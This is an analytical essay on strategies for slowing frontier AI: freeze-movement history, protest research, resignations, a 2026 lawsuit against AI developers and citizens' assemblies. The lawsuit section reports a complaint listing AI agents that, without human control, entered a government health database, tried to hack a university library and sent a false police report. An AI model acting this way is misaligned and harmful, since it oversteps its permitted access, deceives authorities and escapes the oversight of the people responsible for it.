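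In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a nuclear freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, but later that month it released money for the new MX missile. The Senate rejected the freeze in October. In 1984 Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it. Polls had put support for a freeze at around 70%, so many people who wanted one voted for Reagan.

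The freeze never happened, but several historians think the movement changed Reagan's policy. Lawrence Wittner argues in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003) that protest in America and Europe pushed the administration into arms talks and softer language. Reagan began saying in April 1982, soon after the resolution reached Congress, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Jeffrey Knopf's *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) compares several periods of protest and also concludes that the freeze campaign helped bring the administration into negotiations.

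David Meyer is less impressed by the freeze movement. His *A Winter of Discontent* (1990) describes how politicians took up the freeze, turned it into a vague resolution, and left the movement with little to do. Beth Fischer's *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) gives more weight to Reagan's own horror of nuclear war, especially after a NATO exercise in November 1983 that alarmed Soviet leaders. The 1987 treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles is hard to imagine without Mikhail Gorbachev.

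Quiet influence also played a part. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) describes how Western scientists persuaded Soviet colleagues who had influence with Gorbachev to support halting nuclear tests. In 1986 American scientists set up earthquake detectors near the main Soviet test site to show that inspectors could verify a ban. This gave the scientists something practical to offer Moscow, while the marches worked by putting pressure on Washington. AI campaigners have researchers who could do similar work on verification, but so far they have not drawn a crowd close to the size of the one in Central Park.

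### Protests and radical groups

AI protests have been small. In September 2025 a few people went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The London strikers asked DeepMind to commit to stopping if other companies did too. Four months later Hassabis told an interviewer in Davos that he would support a pause if everyone joined. This is weak evidence that the strike worked, because he had wanted a slower, more cooperative approach since before he founded DeepMind, and he did not commit to anything.

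PauseAI protested outside DeepMind that summer because Google had released a model before publishing its full safety report. In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter, organised by PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking an international promise. Google had already published the report by then, so neither the protest nor the letter can explain its publication. A photo caption in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) described the demonstrators outside a New York city council hearing on AI safety in autumn 2026 as "a small group".

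One reader defended Leahy and Gabe's complaint by appealing to the radical flank effect, the idea that an extreme group makes moderate ones look reasonable. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. All participants read the same description of a moderate group, along with a description of a second group in the same movement that was either moderate or radical. When the second group was radical, participants saw the first group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more.

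The effect came from radical tactics, such as destroying property, not from radical demands. So the experiments give little support to the reader's argument, which was about demanding a complete halt. A peaceful campaign for a ban may help in other ways, but we shouldn't expect it to make a licensing law more popular by contrast.

A field study by Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) found a smaller effect. They surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after the British group Just Stop Oil spent several days blocking the M25, London's orbital motorway, in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. It rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil, which fits the theory, but the study had no comparison group that had missed the protests.

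Radical tactics tend to hurt the movements that use them. Extreme protests reduced support for the movement in six experiments by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020). AI campaigners have an extra reason for caution because the moderates they might help depend on access to companies. In November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors after a reported threat from a former member of the protest group Stop AI. The group had already broken with him and said it was committed to nonviolence. An incident like that makes it easier for a company to treat all its critics as a security problem.

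### Leaving a company, or staying

Resignations attract attention because the person leaving gives something up. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. After journalists published the terms, OpenAI released former employees from such agreements and let them keep their shares. Companies have rarely changed their conduct so demonstrably, but the leaked documents mattered as much as the resignation, and OpenAI gave up little by making the change.

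Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 reached far more people. Coxon had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic and accused them of developing advanced AI irresponsibly. Open Magazine says his resignation helped bring a specialists' argument to the wider public. Soon afterwards Amodei published his call for pacing, and Altman and Musk supported it. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) calls this a rare moment of agreement between competitors.

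Coxon's resignation probably didn't cause all of this. AI companies' employees had already asked in July for the means to slow down, and Amodei gave other reasons for changing his mind. His essay is nearly 4,000 words long, so he may have started it before Coxon left. The resignation probably affected how many people read the essay more than whether Amodei wrote it. The attention didn't persuade Trump, who continued to oppose a slowdown.

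In October Bengio published an open letter asking employees of frontier companies to consider leaving. Craig Scott (2026), in *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks*, sees this as a way to buy time for regulation and for AI that is safe by design. Nobody can easily measure whether the letter worked, because people often leave AI companies and seldom say exactly why.

The effect of resignations depends on who resigns. If ten of a company's hundred safety researchers leave, the company loses a tenth of its safety work and almost none of its speed. It would lose some speed if ten pretraining specialists left, provided they didn't join a competitor. Bengio's letter will appeal most to safety researchers, whose departure could do the most harm unless their public testimony is worth more than their work.

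In *Against SURA* (SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), Scott Alexander argued for staying. His first choice is a pause that everyone accepts, including governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that care most about safety. If both fail, he wants those companies to build powerful AI as far ahead of the others as they can, use the lead to work on safety, and release the AI at the last possible moment. This last plan is very close to the secret leader strategy, and it requires careful people to stay where they are.

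Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* that the plan has the same practical effect as an openly nationalist one. He says both amount to "we are the good guys, and so we should accelerate". He thinks AI circles around San Francisco have moved from wanting a large coalition to trusting a small one. In a reply that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander says he does favour bargains in which everyone gains, and accepts that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause.

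That risk considerably weakens his third option. A company that prepares to race in case talks fail must keep hiring, raising money and training larger models, and its rivals see those preparations more clearly than its hope for a pause. Buterin's position also has a gap, because a company can keep operating after all its worried staff have left. Leaving works best if many people go together and governments are ready to act on what they say.

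A related worry is that the people who warn about AI have become too attached to those who build it. Williams (2026) argues this about effective altruism in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*. The movement tries to do the most good with limited resources and has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety. Williams wants others to take the lead. Staff with shares in an AI company can still be sincere, but outsiders have good reason to discount their advice to keep developing AI.

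### Asking a judge to stop the race

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) describes a narrower target, advanced systems that spread biological weapons and cyberattacks.

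The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents in which AI agents, acting without human control, got into an Australian government health database, tried to hack a university's digital library, and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The complaint adds that OpenAI took days to discover the July attack by its own agents.

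To sue, the nonprofits must first show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice, as private plaintiffs have had to do since 2004. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test if it had to divert staff and resources to counter the practice. The judge would then have to be willing to halt one of the country's largest industries, a decision most judges would rather leave to Congress.

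If the suit succeeded, a court order would bind five leading American developers at once. That would solve a problem every voluntary plan has faced, because none of the five would lose ground to the others and they would not need an agreement that antitrust law might forbid. The order would not bind Chinese companies. Even a failed suit could force the companies to hand over internal documents if it lasted long enough, as Musk's case made OpenAI's early emails public.

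One possible harm is that the companies' lawyers will now advise executives to say less about AI's risks, because the complaint uses the companies' own warnings as evidence against them. The suit is too recent to have changed anything measurable. Democrats had won back Congress nine days before the suit was filed and were already promising to regulate AI, so any new federal law will have other causes too.

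### Who should speak for caution?

The most prominent advocates of slowing down are now the people who run the AI companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but doesn't think he should set the pace. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Karpf observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale, and that all of Amodei's proposals would suit Anthropic, which already follows many of the practices it wants the law to require.

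Karpf argues that bank supervisors have power because the law puts them in the bank and the government can impose heavy fines, while an embedded evaluator whom Anthropic invites has neither advantage. Karpf also asks who would pay these evaluators. If Anthropic offers about $400,000 for an entry-level job and the evaluator at the next desk earns $80,000, the evaluator will sooner or later apply to Anthropic.

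A proposal can benefit the person who makes it and still be good. The law Amodei wants, for example, would let the government block Anthropic's models too. But an executive's support lasts only as long as the company's interests allow, which is a reason to turn these proposals into law while executives still favour them.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes that a citizens' assembly, rather than companies or governments, decide how fast frontier AI develops. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both. In such assemblies, ordinary people chosen largely by lot hear from experts, deliberate and vote. The members would know far more than poll respondents and would have no financial stake in AI companies.

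Citizens' assemblies have worked when a government was committed to acting on the result. Ireland convened 99 citizens in 2016 to consider its ban on abortion, among other questions. They recommended ending the ban, and 66% of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. France gathered 150 citizens to propose climate policies in 2019. President Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter", then dropped or weakened many of them. A global assembly on AI would have no government behind it, so the US and Chinese governments would have to agree in advance to listen to it.
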